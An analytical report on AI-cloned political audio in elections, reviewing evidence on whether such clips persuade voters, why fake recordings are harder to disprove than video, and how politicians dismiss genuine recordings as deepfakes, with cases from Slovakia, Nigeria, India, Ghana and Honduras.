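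Comments under a post are slightly better evidence of belief. In March 2024 the Israeli presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording on X in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss attacking civilians. A Sudanese fact-checking team found that it was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 106 of the most-liked comments and judged 82.1% distrustful and 9.4% trusting. The distrustful group included some people who doubted Gould's account of the recording but accepted the voice as real and defended what Burhan had supposedly said, so the share who believed the recording was probably above 9.4%. Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrustful comments concerned AI. Popular comments are also a poor sample of listeners, and Sudan was at war, with no election under way.

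No known report ties riots or other unrest in the elections covered here to a particular synthetic recording.

### Did a clip swing the Slovak election?

In the Slovak clip, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the September 2023 election with the journalist Monika Tódová. The International Press Institute describes the clip as poor-quality audio with subtitles over a still picture of the two. Both immediately denied that the conversation had taken place, and several fact-checking organisations confirmed that the clip was fake. It came out during the legally required silence period before the vote, when the media could not discuss election news. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

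Within two months, The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said in its subheading that the fake had "swung a recent national election". An article from Université Gustave Eiffel, a French university, repeats the claim as fact in a discussion of elections in Africa. The research paper *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* makes a more specific claim, that the clip led disenchanted voters to turn out for Fico, but its abstract describes the analysis as speculative because data were lacking.

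All these claims rest on the clip's timing and on a surprising result. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, explains why that is not enough. The result was surprising partly because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead. Those polls probably understated Fico's vote, because his supporters were distrustful and less willing to talk to pollsters. The commentary also cites a Slovak news report in which the director of the polling company Focus admitted a mistake.

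Pollsters also conduct exit polls after people have voted, so the answers should already reflect any votes the clip changed. A gap between the exit poll and the count therefore points to a polling error. A lead in earlier polls that then disappeared would fit a late effect better, but any other late change of mind, or ordinary polling error, could explain it equally well.

De Nadal and Jančárik point to several other reasons for Fico's victory. Websites and social media accounts had promoted pro-Kremlin stories since at least 2010, and support for Ukraine was weakening. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. People with these views would have found the clip easy to believe, but many of them were presumably not going to vote for Šimečka anyway, which limits how many votes it could have taken from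 him.

Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister who supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, posted the clip to more than 10,000 Telegram followers, probably few of them Progressive Slovakia voters. The clip might have persuaded some of Fico's less committed supporters to turn out, but nobody has compared turnout among people who heard it with turnout among similar people who didn't. De Nadal and Jančárik leave open the possibility that it had some effect. They note that the clip seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels and that prominent politicians shared it, while much of what happens in private messaging remains hidden. The claim that the clip swung the election is unproven, so it can't support similar claims about Nigeria or Pakistan.

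### Experiments in Kenya, South Africa and India

Researchers can solve the comparison problem with an experiment that randomly assigns what each person sees. In a survey of 7,000 Kenyans, Wack and Prochaska showed respondents a generated clip of presidential candidates discussing their part in an invented corruption scheme. Comments from supposed viewers appeared beneath the clip and varied in how sceptical they were. Support for the politician fell when the comments did not mention that the clip was synthetic, and sceptical comments partly restored it. Respondents also dismissed deepfakes of their own candidate more readily than deepfakes of an opponent.

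This is the best evidence from any of the three regions that a political deepfake can damage its target. It comes from survey answers about a politician, so it does not show that respondents would have voted differently weeks later. The result for comments is especially relevant to voice notes, because a voice note forwarded on WhatsApp arrives without the replies it received in other groups. A clip on X or Facebook may collect sceptical replies that every later viewer can read.

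In *Synthetic Diversity*, Wack and Parry (2025) tested a different use of AI in South Africa. Groups campaigning for the Western Cape's independence, a cause associated with the white minority, had published adverts showing AI-generated non-white supporters. Wack and Parry recreated one advert with a speaker who was white, Black or "people of color" (an official category in South Africa), and analysed answers from 875 residents of the province. The speakers did not impersonate real people, so the experiment is more relevant to the invented voters in Bangladesh and Brazil than to voice clones.

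Changing the speaker from white to Black had no statistically significant effect on respondents' own warmth towards the movement or on how much support they thought it had. Among Black respondents, a Black speaker raised estimates of how many other people supported independence (p = 0.028), but the effect on their own support was not significant (p = 0.065). The abstract describes speakers of the viewer's own ethnicity as more effective on both measures, which is more than these results justify. One significant result among several comparisons could easily be chance. Labelling the video as AI-generated made no measurable difference.

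The Indian experiments did not use cloned voices. In *Campaign Deepfakes and Affective Polarization* (2025), Neyazi, Tan and Kuru gave 1,627 people news stories about the growing use of deepfakes in the 2024 campaign. Reading that rival parties used deepfakes did not make partisans more hostile to those parties or their leaders. *Preaching to the converted* describes an experiment, within a representative post-election survey, that tested messages imitating campaign misinformation about religion. The messages moved some of the sponsoring party's supporters towards its position but did not persuade anyone else, and corrections worked easily on those supporters.

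But false messages may do harm without winning votes. *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* (Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad, 2025) found that, after West Bengal's 2021 state election, people who had read misinformation about a divided community expressed more hostility towards the other group. The "religious war" remark attributed to Obi might have a similar effect, but nobody has tested this.

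There are no known comparable experiments from Latin America, and no known experiment from any of the three regions has tested a politician's cloned voice without pictures.

### Is a fake voice more convincing than a fake headline?

The best direct comparison of audio with other media comes from the United States. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, reports two experiments run in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. In the first, participants scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real news stories. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text or a comedy sketch. Others included an attack advert of the kind used in real campaigns, or nothing extra.

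WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the fake scandal about Warren deceived 42% of people as video, 44% as audio and 42% as text. These differences were not statistically significant. The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or the attack advert.

In the second experiment, the same participants tried to pick out deepfakes from eight news videos. They did better when the content was sensational: 89% correctly identified a fake clip of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton criticised an opponent's tax plan. This suggests that the dramatic boycott and withdrawal announcements in Pakistan and Argentina were among the easier fakes to doubt. A cloned voice making a slightly unpopular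 remark about fuel prices might go undetected for longer, though it would do less damage.

Recognising a fake may not undo the harm. *Deepfake vids degrade political reputations even when viewers know they're fake* describes an experiment in which researchers questioned more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults three times over a week in 2021. It reports that the videos hurt politicians even among viewers who knew they were false. Fact-checkers usually aim to correct false beliefs, which may be only part of the damage.

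The partisan pattern in these results seems to apply in Kano or Karachi too, since Kenyan and Indian respondents also judged false material by which side it helped. The percentages are much less likely to apply there. American participants came across the Warren scandal in a feed full of real news, in a language with many fact-checkers. A Hausa speaker who gets a voice note from a cousin may have no other source to check it against, which would make it easier to believe. But people who have heard many fake political recordings may have learned to ignore them. The material also dates from 2020, and Barari and colleagues made it with the help of a professional actor, so 44% is at best a rough guide to how many people would believe a modern clone.

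### Growing doubt about real recordings

Synthetic audio might lower trust even if it persuades nobody. In an early experiment described by Good Authority, a political science website, people watched versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Trump. The versions that hid that the video was fake were no more likely to convince viewers that Obama had said it than the version that revealed it, but they left more viewers unsure whether the video was real.

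Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, found a similar shift in listening tests, where listeners had become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes. In 35,532 judgments by 1,768 people, listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fake samples, about the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 baseline. But their accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%.

This is good evidence that listeners now doubt real speech more often, at least when someone has asked them to look for fakes. But a comparison between two years cannot show whether better clones, warnings about AI or something else caused the change, and it does not connect the change to elections. South Africa's electoral commission reported that fewer people felt able to recognise fake news than in 2023, but it did not attribute the decline to any recording.

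### How many votes could a clip move?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an election has 10 million voters and 5% of them (500,000) hear a false recording of a candidate. If 40% of those listeners (200,000) believe it, and 2% of the believers switch to the candidate's main rival, the recording moves 4,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points.

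The table changes one or more of these inputs. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Scenario | Voters | Hear it | Believe it | Believers who switch | Votes moved | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 million | 5% | 40% | 2% | 4,000 | 0.08 |
| Wider reach | 10 million | 30% | 40% | 2% | 24,000 | 0.48 |
| More damaging content | 10 million | 5% | 40% | 10% | 20,000 | 0.40 |
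| Wider reach and more damaging | 10 million | 30% | 40% | 10% | 120,000 | 2.40 |
| False withdrawal | 10 million | 5% | 20% | 15% | 15,000 | 0.30 |
| Local council race | 20,000 | 50% | 40% | 5% | 200 | 2.00 |

Fewer people may believe a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing than one containing an insult. But those who believe it may vote for someone else to avoid wasting their vote, without changing their opinion of any candidate.

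Voters are no easier to persuade in a small electorate. With the starting example's percentages, a clip in the council race would switch only eight votes from one candidate to the other. But eight votes could overturn a lead of 15, and one popular WhatsApp group or radio station might reach half the town. The 4,000 votes switched in the national example would change the result only if the lead were below 8,000.

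These calculations leave out several things that could shrink the effect. Voters who believe the recording and stay at home change the margin by half as much as those who switch to the opponent. Some of the candidate's supporters may turn out in anger at the forgery, and a correction may win back others. The recording may also reach mostly people who already oppose its target.

Effects of this size are very hard to detect. In the starting example, 0.8% of the people who hear the clip abandon the candidate. An experiment that asked people whether they planned to vote for the candidate would need about 61,000 people who hear the clip and as many who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, assuming that half of them support the candidate to begin with. Opinion polls are also too imprecise. A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about six points on the gap between two evenly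 matched candidates, far more than the largest effect in the table.

### Were the fears overstated?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. A new message has to compete with party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances, which already shape voters' choices. Campaigns spend huge sums trying to change minds and mostly fail. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. They also cite an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable US voters, which had only small effects on turnout. One voice note is unlikely to do much more than months of repeated adverts.

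That argument is persuasive for clips meant to damage a candidate's reputation in a national race. It applies less well to clips falsely announcing that a candidate has withdrawn, which misinform voters about their options and can work without changing their loyalties. Most of the evidence is also American, and Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic systems. Some of the elections covered here fit that description poorly, such as Pakistan's in 2024, held while Imran Khan was in prison.

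The Munich Security Conference (2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing election results with polls, and saw no clear sign that AI had swung any election by that autumn. This comparison could reveal a very large effect but would miss everything in the table above. It also has the same weakness as the Slovak claim, because whether a result matches the polls doesn't prove whether a recording mattered.

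CIVICUS also accepts that the predicted surge of deepfakes did not happen in 2024, but warns that a smaller impact does not mean there is no threat. De Nadal and Jančárik add that low average exposure to misinformation can be misleading, because a small group may still have a disproportionate influence on politics. These are reasons to keep looking for effects, especially where people get their news through private messages, but they are not evidence that a recording changed a result.

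For national elections, Simon and Altay have the better case. To shift the vote by several points, a clip would have to reach much of the country and change the minds of an unusually large share of listeners, and no known recording has done both. The question is much more open for local races, where a few hundred votes can decide the result, one recording could reach most of the electorate, and the researchers, pollsters and fact-checkers who might notice an effect are seldom present.

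## Why is a fake recording harder to disprove than a fake video?

Fact-checkers widely regard audio as harder to debunk than video. In 2024 shirin anlen, who ran WITNESS's rapid-response service, told GIJN that audio fakes seemed the easiest to make and the hardest to detect. Four of the six cases the service had by then investigated in depth were audio. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) still ranked audio as the most challenging kind of AI manipulation. But newsrooms tend to send WITNESS the clips they could not resolve themselves, so its caseload would look difficult whatever the medium. Experiments that present the same speech with and without pictures are a fairer test, and most find a modest gap between the two.

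### The same speech with and without pictures

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) asked 1,006 people to judge whether speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were real or had been fabricated with cloned voices and altered lip movements. People were right 65% of the time from audio alone and 74% from video with sound. With only a transcript, they were right 58% of the time, a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

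Those participants knew that some of the speeches might be fake, but a voter opening a voice note usually has no such warning. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each clip. About 32% of responses to the fake videos expressed suspicion, compared with 6% for the real ones. For audio the figures were 13% and 9%, so unprompted listeners were only slightly more suspicious of the fakes. This is the best evidence that fakes are harder to spot without video.

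Real footage can help a forger too. The same researchers dubbed real speeches with an actor reading the same words. People recognised the actor about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the politician speaking. This may have helped the forgers who put new voices on footage of Pakistani politicians, although the new words did not match the lip movements.

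Other studies find little or no gap between audio and video. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,276 people in a survey designed to resemble a social media feed. Participants correctly classified 53.7% of audio clips, 54.5% of videos with sound and 50.7% of silent videos. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, the invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren deceived about as many people in audio as in video. A meta-analysis of 56 studies, cited by Müller, even found that people detect audio fakes best, at 62% compared with 55.5% across all media, but the studies used different fakes and the audio ones may have been cruder.

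People who are looking for fakes seem to be between zero and ten points less accurate at spotting them when they have only the audio and no picture. The drop is probably larger for people who aren't looking for fakes, but the evidence for that is one experiment with 200 participants.

### How well can people hear a clone?

Early results were moderately encouraging. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, played 529 people clips in English or Mandarin. In each language, the clips were either recorded by one woman or generated to imitate her voice. Listeners spotted 73% of the fakes but also mistook about a third of the genuine clips for fakes, and results were similar in both languages. Hearing five examples beforehand improved accuracy by less than four percentage points, and replaying a clip did not help.

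In one study, some listeners heard real and synthetic versions of the same sentence side by side and identified the fake 86% of the time. People checking an invented phone call can't make that comparison, because no genuine version exists.

The software behind those fakes was already outdated in 2023. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested ElevenLabs clones of 220 people's voices. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener said yes 83% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged single clips, and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

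Recognising a politician's voice is therefore weak evidence that the politician spoke. This applies to Ajit Pawar's claim that he recognised the voices in the Maharashtra bitcoin recordings, although he had known the supposed speakers for years, whereas these listeners were judging strangers.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could hardly tell voice clones from real people. Fifty British listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test with 50 more people, the figures were 70% and 72%. They had removed breaths and background noise from both sets of recordings, so listeners lacked some of the clues that fact-checkers use.

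Asking many people whether a clip is fake helps only if each of them can hear some difference. When Mai and colleagues averaged their listeners' ratings of each clip, the averages separated real from fake about as well as a detector trained on the same voices. Averaging would do little for clones as good as those that Lavan and colleagues made, because listeners would be guessing.

*Can You Tell It's AI?*, a study of scam calls, points out that most experiments on detecting fake voices use short clips without context. Most also use strangers' voices, whereas voters may have listened to a president for years. Familiarity with a voice might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which accuracy rose to about 80% for famous speakers. In the 2025 study itself, knowing the voice made no significant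 difference to the Japanese listeners' accuracy.

Specialists also have trouble with good clones. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two of the three people in the Czech Republic who routinely compare voices for criminal cases. The two judged by ear 16 genuine Czech sentences and 16 made with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. One accepted all the genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the fakes. The other caught all the fakes but called 11 of the genuine sentences synthetic. They had marked nearly all their wrong answers as uncertain.

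One examiner then analysed the recordings with the usual forensic software, which compares a disputed recording with a known sample and produces a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means the observed similarity is ten times more probable if the same person is speaking than if two different people are. Genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four fully synthetic ElevenLabs recordings scored within that range, at 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. When only one sentence in four was cloned, the examiner missed three out of four recordings.

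The study had two examiners and four speakers, so it can show that this mistake happens but not how often. The finding still weakens the best evidence that the Obi–Oyedepo call is real, which is the judgment of PRNigeria's three experts that the voices were real. An expert can be right that a recording sounds like Peter Obi without having tested whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Listeners who don't know the language

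San Segundo and colleagues played the same 80 clips, half of them ElevenLabs clones, to 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese. Almost none of the listeners knew the other language.

| Share of fakes caught | Spanish audiobooks | Spanish interviews | Japanese audiobooks | Japanese interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish listeners | 51% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| Japanese listeners | 37% | 39% | 65% | 49% |

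The Japanese listeners scored worse than guessing on Spanish fakes because they tended to accept whatever they heard as human. They took 63% of the fake Spanish audiobook clips for human speech, and 66% of the genuine ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Knowing the language did not always help, since Spanish listeners did no better on Spanish audiobooks than on Japanese ones. The Spanish listeners may also have had an advantage unrelated to language, because 39% of them had some training in linguistics.

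Larger studies find a smaller effect. Cooke and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for audio in languages that listeners spoke and 52.3% for foreign languages. Müller found no significant advantage for native English speakers, but the non-native speakers in that study were playing an English-language game, so they presumably understood English.

No known listening experiment has used Hausa, Bengali, Nepali or any other African or South Asian language. The Spanish and Japanese results suggest that a checker in Lagos who speaks no Hausa shouldn't trust their own impression of a Hausa clip, but how much worse they would do than a Hausa speaker is unknown. Wojciak and anlen report that specialists working with WITNESS who did not know the local language had to rely entirely on their software and could not spot its mistakes.

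### What a sound file lacks

A video shows the speaker's mouth and surroundings, and either can expose a forgery. Soch Fact Check could see that Sher Afzal Marwat's lips did not match the boycott announcement. The people who checked a purported recording of Mahamudu Bawumia insulting voters had only audio, so they relied largely on accent and pitch.

Background sound partly makes up for the lack of a picture. Sam Ojo, an audio and video editor, told Dubawa that a recording supposedly made in a market or a church is suspicious if it is too quiet. But the Nigerian journalist Kunle Adebajo pointed out in the same article that forgers can add background noise and even breathing afterwards, so background noise is hardly evidence that a recording is real.

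Sound is also harder to search than video. A search engine can match a single frame of video with earlier copies of the footage, even if a forger has replaced every word, but checkers have to transcribe a sound file before they can search for its contents. Even splices of real speech are hard to trace. To find the speeches behind the Atiku recording, fact-checkers might have had to search years of rallies and interviews for a few seconds of matching sound.

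A forger can fake audio without AI by using a human mimic, but on video the mimic would also need a lookalike or dubbed footage. In 2025 a leaked call circulated in Georgia in which Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, a clergyman, appeared to withdraw his support for protests. Fact-checkers asked WITNESS whether AI had made the recording and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. An AI detector could have addressed only the first question.

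People may be better than software at catching human mimics, however. In a study by Groh and colleagues, 302 people recognised as fake 83% of the fake videos of Trump and Biden voiced by actors, but only 72% of those voiced by text-to-speech. Trump's and Biden's voices are unusually well known, and listeners would find it harder to catch someone imitating a district councillor.

### What a leaked call lacks

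Hundreds of people may witness a public speech, and some will film it. A private call may have no witnesses except the two speakers, who both have reasons to deny an embarrassing conversation. Obi said the call with Oyedepo was fake, but no neutral person had been listening. As GIJN notes, journalists cannot prove that a candidate never said something, so they have to investigate where the clip came from.

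Poor sound makes a fake recording harder to disprove because people expect it in a secret recording. A flat voice or a burst of static might come from cloning software, a cheap phone or a microphone hidden in a pocket. GIJN adds that a real person reading a script under pressure can also sound unnatural. Forgers can exploit this uncertainty by adding noise, as someone may have done with the Imran Khan boycott clip.

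Copying a recording makes the sound even worse. Before Bolivia's 2025 election, WITNESS received audio of an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt the vote. The file was a recording of the leak playing on another device, so analysts could not tell which flaws were already in the leak. Copying also makes detection software less reliable.

DW advises fact-checkers to establish what someone said, who said it, where and when. A voice note that has passed through several private chats usually provides only the words. The former police officer who publicised the Maharashtra bitcoin notes said that someone had sent them to him, so fact-checkers could not examine the recording device or question the first sender. If a recording has no date, a politician also can't disprove it by showing that he was somewhere else at the time.

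The remaining option is to compare the voice with known recordings, which works better for famous people because more recordings of them exist. When a leaked recording seemed to capture the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure discussing his influence over the media, one team of experts cloned his voice and compared the leak with the clone. Wojciak and anlen found the method very informative, but it requires advanced skills and enough genuine speech to copy. An expert could not learn from a single radio interview how a village council candidate sounds when tired, angry or on a bad phone line.

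Carefully comparing a recording with a person's real speech is slow. Chioma Iruke, of Nigeria's Centre for Democracy and Development, told the fact-checking organisation Dubawa that tracking how someone speaks can take a week and sometimes months. Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a fact-checker at Dubawa, stopped investigating some audio claims during the 2023 election because she could not be confident enough in a verdict.

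### When video is no easier

The experiments that favour video are getting old. Groh and colleagues made their fakes with 2023 lip-syncing software, and video generators have improved a great deal since then. In 2025 WITNESS examined an AI-generated video of a news anchor discussing Ecuador's referendum. It had consistent lighting, believable gestures and complicated camera movements, so a checker looking for a badly drawn mouth would have found little. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) notes that people judging video often rely on visual cues that don't distinguish real from fake. A convincing picture may therefore lead these viewers to believe a fake voice.

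Many video detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use on footage of explosions or night-time operations. They can also fail when a face is visible. WITNESS's tools gave no conclusive result on a low-resolution clip of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture. A clear recording of one person talking should be easier to test than a shaky video of a crowd, because the software can analyse the voice from beginning to end. Experts can sometimes assess poor recordings too. In an Indonesian case, they confirmed a detector's result on a poor recording of a minister supposedly berating his staff.

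Some audio fakes were also quickly disproved because of what the speaker said. A Ghanaian recording about a rigging plot mentioned an official post that does not exist, and another recording had Rahul Gandhi taking the oath as prime minister prematurely.

### Is it the sound or the missing context?

Six well-known recordings from the three regions make it possible to separate the two, at least roughly.

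| | Outsiders could check the claim or find the original | Outsiders could do neither |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | Khan's boycott call (Pakistan), the rigging plot (Ghana) | Martí Batres discussing a nomination (Mexico) |
| Video | Mauricio Macri's withdrawal announcement (Argentina), Muhammad Basharat Raja's boycott (Pakistan) | Swarnim Wagle's talk with Modi (Nepal) |

Fact-checkers or events showed that the four claims in the middle column were false, whether or not the clip had pictures. Nobody has settled either case on the right, even though the Nepali clip is a video. These six prominent cases are not a representative sample, but they fit the experiments, in which removing the picture usually made only a modest difference. Most of the difficulty seems to come from missing context: an original, a neutral witness, a date or a known sender.

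The audio format still matters because there are no lip movements to check and no video frames to search for. Missing context also seems normal in audio. Few people would wonder why a secretly recorded phone call has no pictures, but they might well ask who filmed a private meeting and from where. But Macri's party could have refuted the fake announcement just as fast if it had been a voice note. A hidden-camera video of Batres would have given experts a face to examine, but they would still have needed another witness from the room.

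## What happens when a genuine recording is called fake?

When context is missing, it is hard to prove whether a recording is genuine or fake. A politician whose real words leak can call the recording AI-generated and hope that nobody can show otherwise. The benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake is called the liar's dividend. Experts have tested disowned recordings in India and Ghana and judged at least some of the material real. Disputes in Honduras and Argentina are harder to judge, because people also deny recordings that are fake.

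### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, who led the BJP in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings of a voice resembling that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister and a member of the rival DMK. Thiaga Rajan called the first clip "machine-generated" and pointed to recent AI songs in the style of famous musicians to show how easy it was to fake a voice. He called the second a deepfake too and blamed it on a "blackmail gang", according to South First's *‘Desperate attempt by blackmail gang,’ says PTR; deems new audio a ‘deepfake’* (2023).

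The detection companies DeepMedia and Reality Defender and a research group at the University of Naples each tested both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023).

| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Length and quality | 26 seconds, noisy | 56 seconds, much clearer |
| What the speaker says | Party colleagues illegally amassed $3.6 billion | Criticises his own party and praises the BJP |
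| DeepMedia | Inconclusive, though the voice sounded as if it might be AI-generated | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
| University of Naples | Matched his voice at first, then less well, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The second clip is very probably Thiaga Rajan's voice. The Naples group reached this conclusion by comparing it with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of his speeches, and the other teams reached it by different methods. DeepMedia also argued that text-to-speech software could hardly produce speech of this quality in English with this southern Indian accent. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be weak for a clip made today.

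It is still unclear whether the first clip is genuine. Thiaga Rajan published his own analysis, citing the clip's distortions as signs of a deepfake, and Reality Defender's result gives his claim some support. He may have been right about one clip and wrong about the other. The same politician released both, but the second clip's authenticity doesn't prove that the first is authentic.

Thiaga Rajan also complained that nobody had claimed to be the source of the recordings. This was a fair point, because without a source nobody could find out what the speaker had said before and after the released excerpts. It is unclear whether the denial helped him. He was no longer finance minister when Rest of World published the results, though he could have lost the post for other reasons.

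### A speech filmed from several angles

During Ghana's 2024 campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, so the promise caused an uproar. His campaign team quickly said the footage was doctored.

Journalists had unusually good material to work with. The broadcaster GHOne asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, but they gave different answers. Comparing copies of the video worked better, because people had filmed the speech from several angles and the speaker's words were the same in every version. Since the campaign still insisted that the footage was fake, the journalists turned to WITNESS's rapid-response service.

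Agunwa and Cobbinah report that four teams of experts found no evidence of AI manipulation. Two of the teams ran detection tools, which also found none. All four pointed out that AI could not then produce full-body deepfakes from several angles with synchronised lips, sound and hand movements. The campaign did not respond to the findings.

The different camera angles are the best evidence here. They would still be good evidence even if AI could now fake such footage, because a forger would have to make several matching videos and get them onto the accounts of people who had been at the rally. If Opoku Prempeh had made the same promise to a mine owner by phone, the experts would have had only his voice to study.

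### Why finding nothing proves so little

One clear trace, such as a join in the middle of a word, is enough to show that someone manipulated a recording, but to show that nobody did, an examiner would have to rule out every method of manipulation, including new ones. Finding no trace is good evidence that a recording is genuine only if the examiner's tests would probably have detected any manipulation.

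In a hypothetical example, a disputed recording is equally likely to be synthetic or genuine, and a detector flags 80% of synthetic recordings and 10% of genuine ones as synthetic. If it flags this recording, the chance that the recording is synthetic rises from 50% to 89%. If it doesn't, the chance that the recording is genuine rises from 50% to 82%. With these numbers, the two results are about equally useful.

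Now suppose the forger would have used a newer cloning tool, whose output the detector catches only 40% of the time. A flag still means an 80% chance that the recording is synthetic, but a clean result means only a 60% chance that it is genuine, little better than the 50% before the test. Running more detectors helps less than one might expect, because detectors trained on similar recordings tend to miss the same fakes.

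Detectors can also support a false denial, since they sometimes flag genuine material as fake. For example, anlen and Wojciak mention an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, that online detectors labelled fake.

A forensic examiner can determine more about a recording with the original file and the device that recorded it. The file may contain the date and the name of the recording app, and the examiner can make new recordings on the same device for comparison. But handing over the device would often identify whoever leaked the recording, so the people best able to prove that it is real may have good reason to keep quiet.

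A case from Honduras shows what examiners can conclude without those things. In 2026 a website and a YouTube channel published the "Hondurasgate" recordings, which supposedly involve President Nasry Asfura and former president Juan Orlando Hernández. Honduran authorities reject the accusations, according to LatinAmerican Post's *Hondurasgate Audios Drag Honduras Into Latin America’s Shadow Media War*. Graudio Forensics, a Spanish company, examined two of the recordings for a private client in its *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026).

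The company had to download the files from YouTube through a converter, which left no useful information about when or how they were recorded. In the first, a voice message, it counted 64 points where the signal dropped to complete silence, and it put the probability of a synthetic voice at 76%. In the second, a phone conversation, it found no such cuts but noted missing frequencies and a lack of hesitation between the speakers, and it put the probability at 72%.

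Graudio Forensics states flatly that the first file is not authentic, but also says that a conclusive examination is impossible without the original files and the recorder. The second statement is safer, because software that mutes pauses can also produce complete silence, and converting a file can remove frequencies. The recordings may well be fake, but these tests could not have proved them genuine either.

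Listeners may doubt a genuine recording even when the speaker stands by it. In May 2023 the account of Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, who leads Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, posted an audio message amid rumours that he was dead. Social media users wondered whether AI had made it. Rest of World reported that an analysis arranged by WITNESS found the message very likely authentic.

### The Honduran election recordings

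A separate set of recordings dominated the weeks before Honduras's general election on 30 November 2025. On 29 October, Johel Zelaya, then attorney general, released audio of what he said was a plot to sabotage the vote. He identified the speakers as Cossette López, who represented the opposition National Party on the electoral council; Tomás Zambrano, the party's leader in Congress; and an unnamed military officer. Prosecutors had received the recordings from Marlon Ochoa, who represented the governing party, Libre, on the council.

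Progressive International (2025), a left-wing political network, wrote that the voice attributed to López says the important thing is to announce that the Liberal candidate, Salvador Nasralla, is winning, not Libre's Rixi Moncada. López and Zambrano said AI had produced the recordings.

Prosecutors said they were certain the files were authentic, according to MercoPress' *Foul play in Honduran elections feared* (2025). They said they relied on their own national and international experts and were not bound by a separate analysis that a foreign company had reportedly done for Libre. Outsiders would need the experts' methods and results to judge whether the prosecutors' certainty was justified.

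The prosecutors were also not neutral. MercoPress describes Zelaya as an ally of President Xiomara Castro of Libre. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Declaración Preliminar* (2025) says that Libre's representatives on the electoral bodies had used state authorities, particularly prosecutors, to take politically motivated legal action against their colleagues. This is a reason to distrust the prosecutors' assurance, but it does not show that anyone forged the audio. López and Zambrano had an equally strong motive to deny a real conversation.

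The election result doesn't show whether the recording is genuine either. The National Party's candidate, Asfura, became president, but people could have discussed a plot they never carried out.

More than a year later, the dispute has moved to the courts but is no closer to being resolved. López sued Ochoa for slander and revealing secrets over his statements to the media. *Cossette López anuncia recurso contra cierre de querella presentada contra Marlon Ochoa* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that a court closed the case in November 2026 because nothing had happened in it for over three months. López says she asked for a trial in September. On 4 December, La Prensa's *Cossette López denuncia desaparición de documento en querella contra Marlon Ochoa* (2026) reported her complaint that this request had disappeared, although she has a stamped original.

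The judge will announce on 10 December whether to reopen the case, according to Ortega's *El 10 de diciembre se conocerá decisión sobre querella de Cossette López* (2026). López's separate suit against Zelaya was still pending in late November, when a request to annul it failed.

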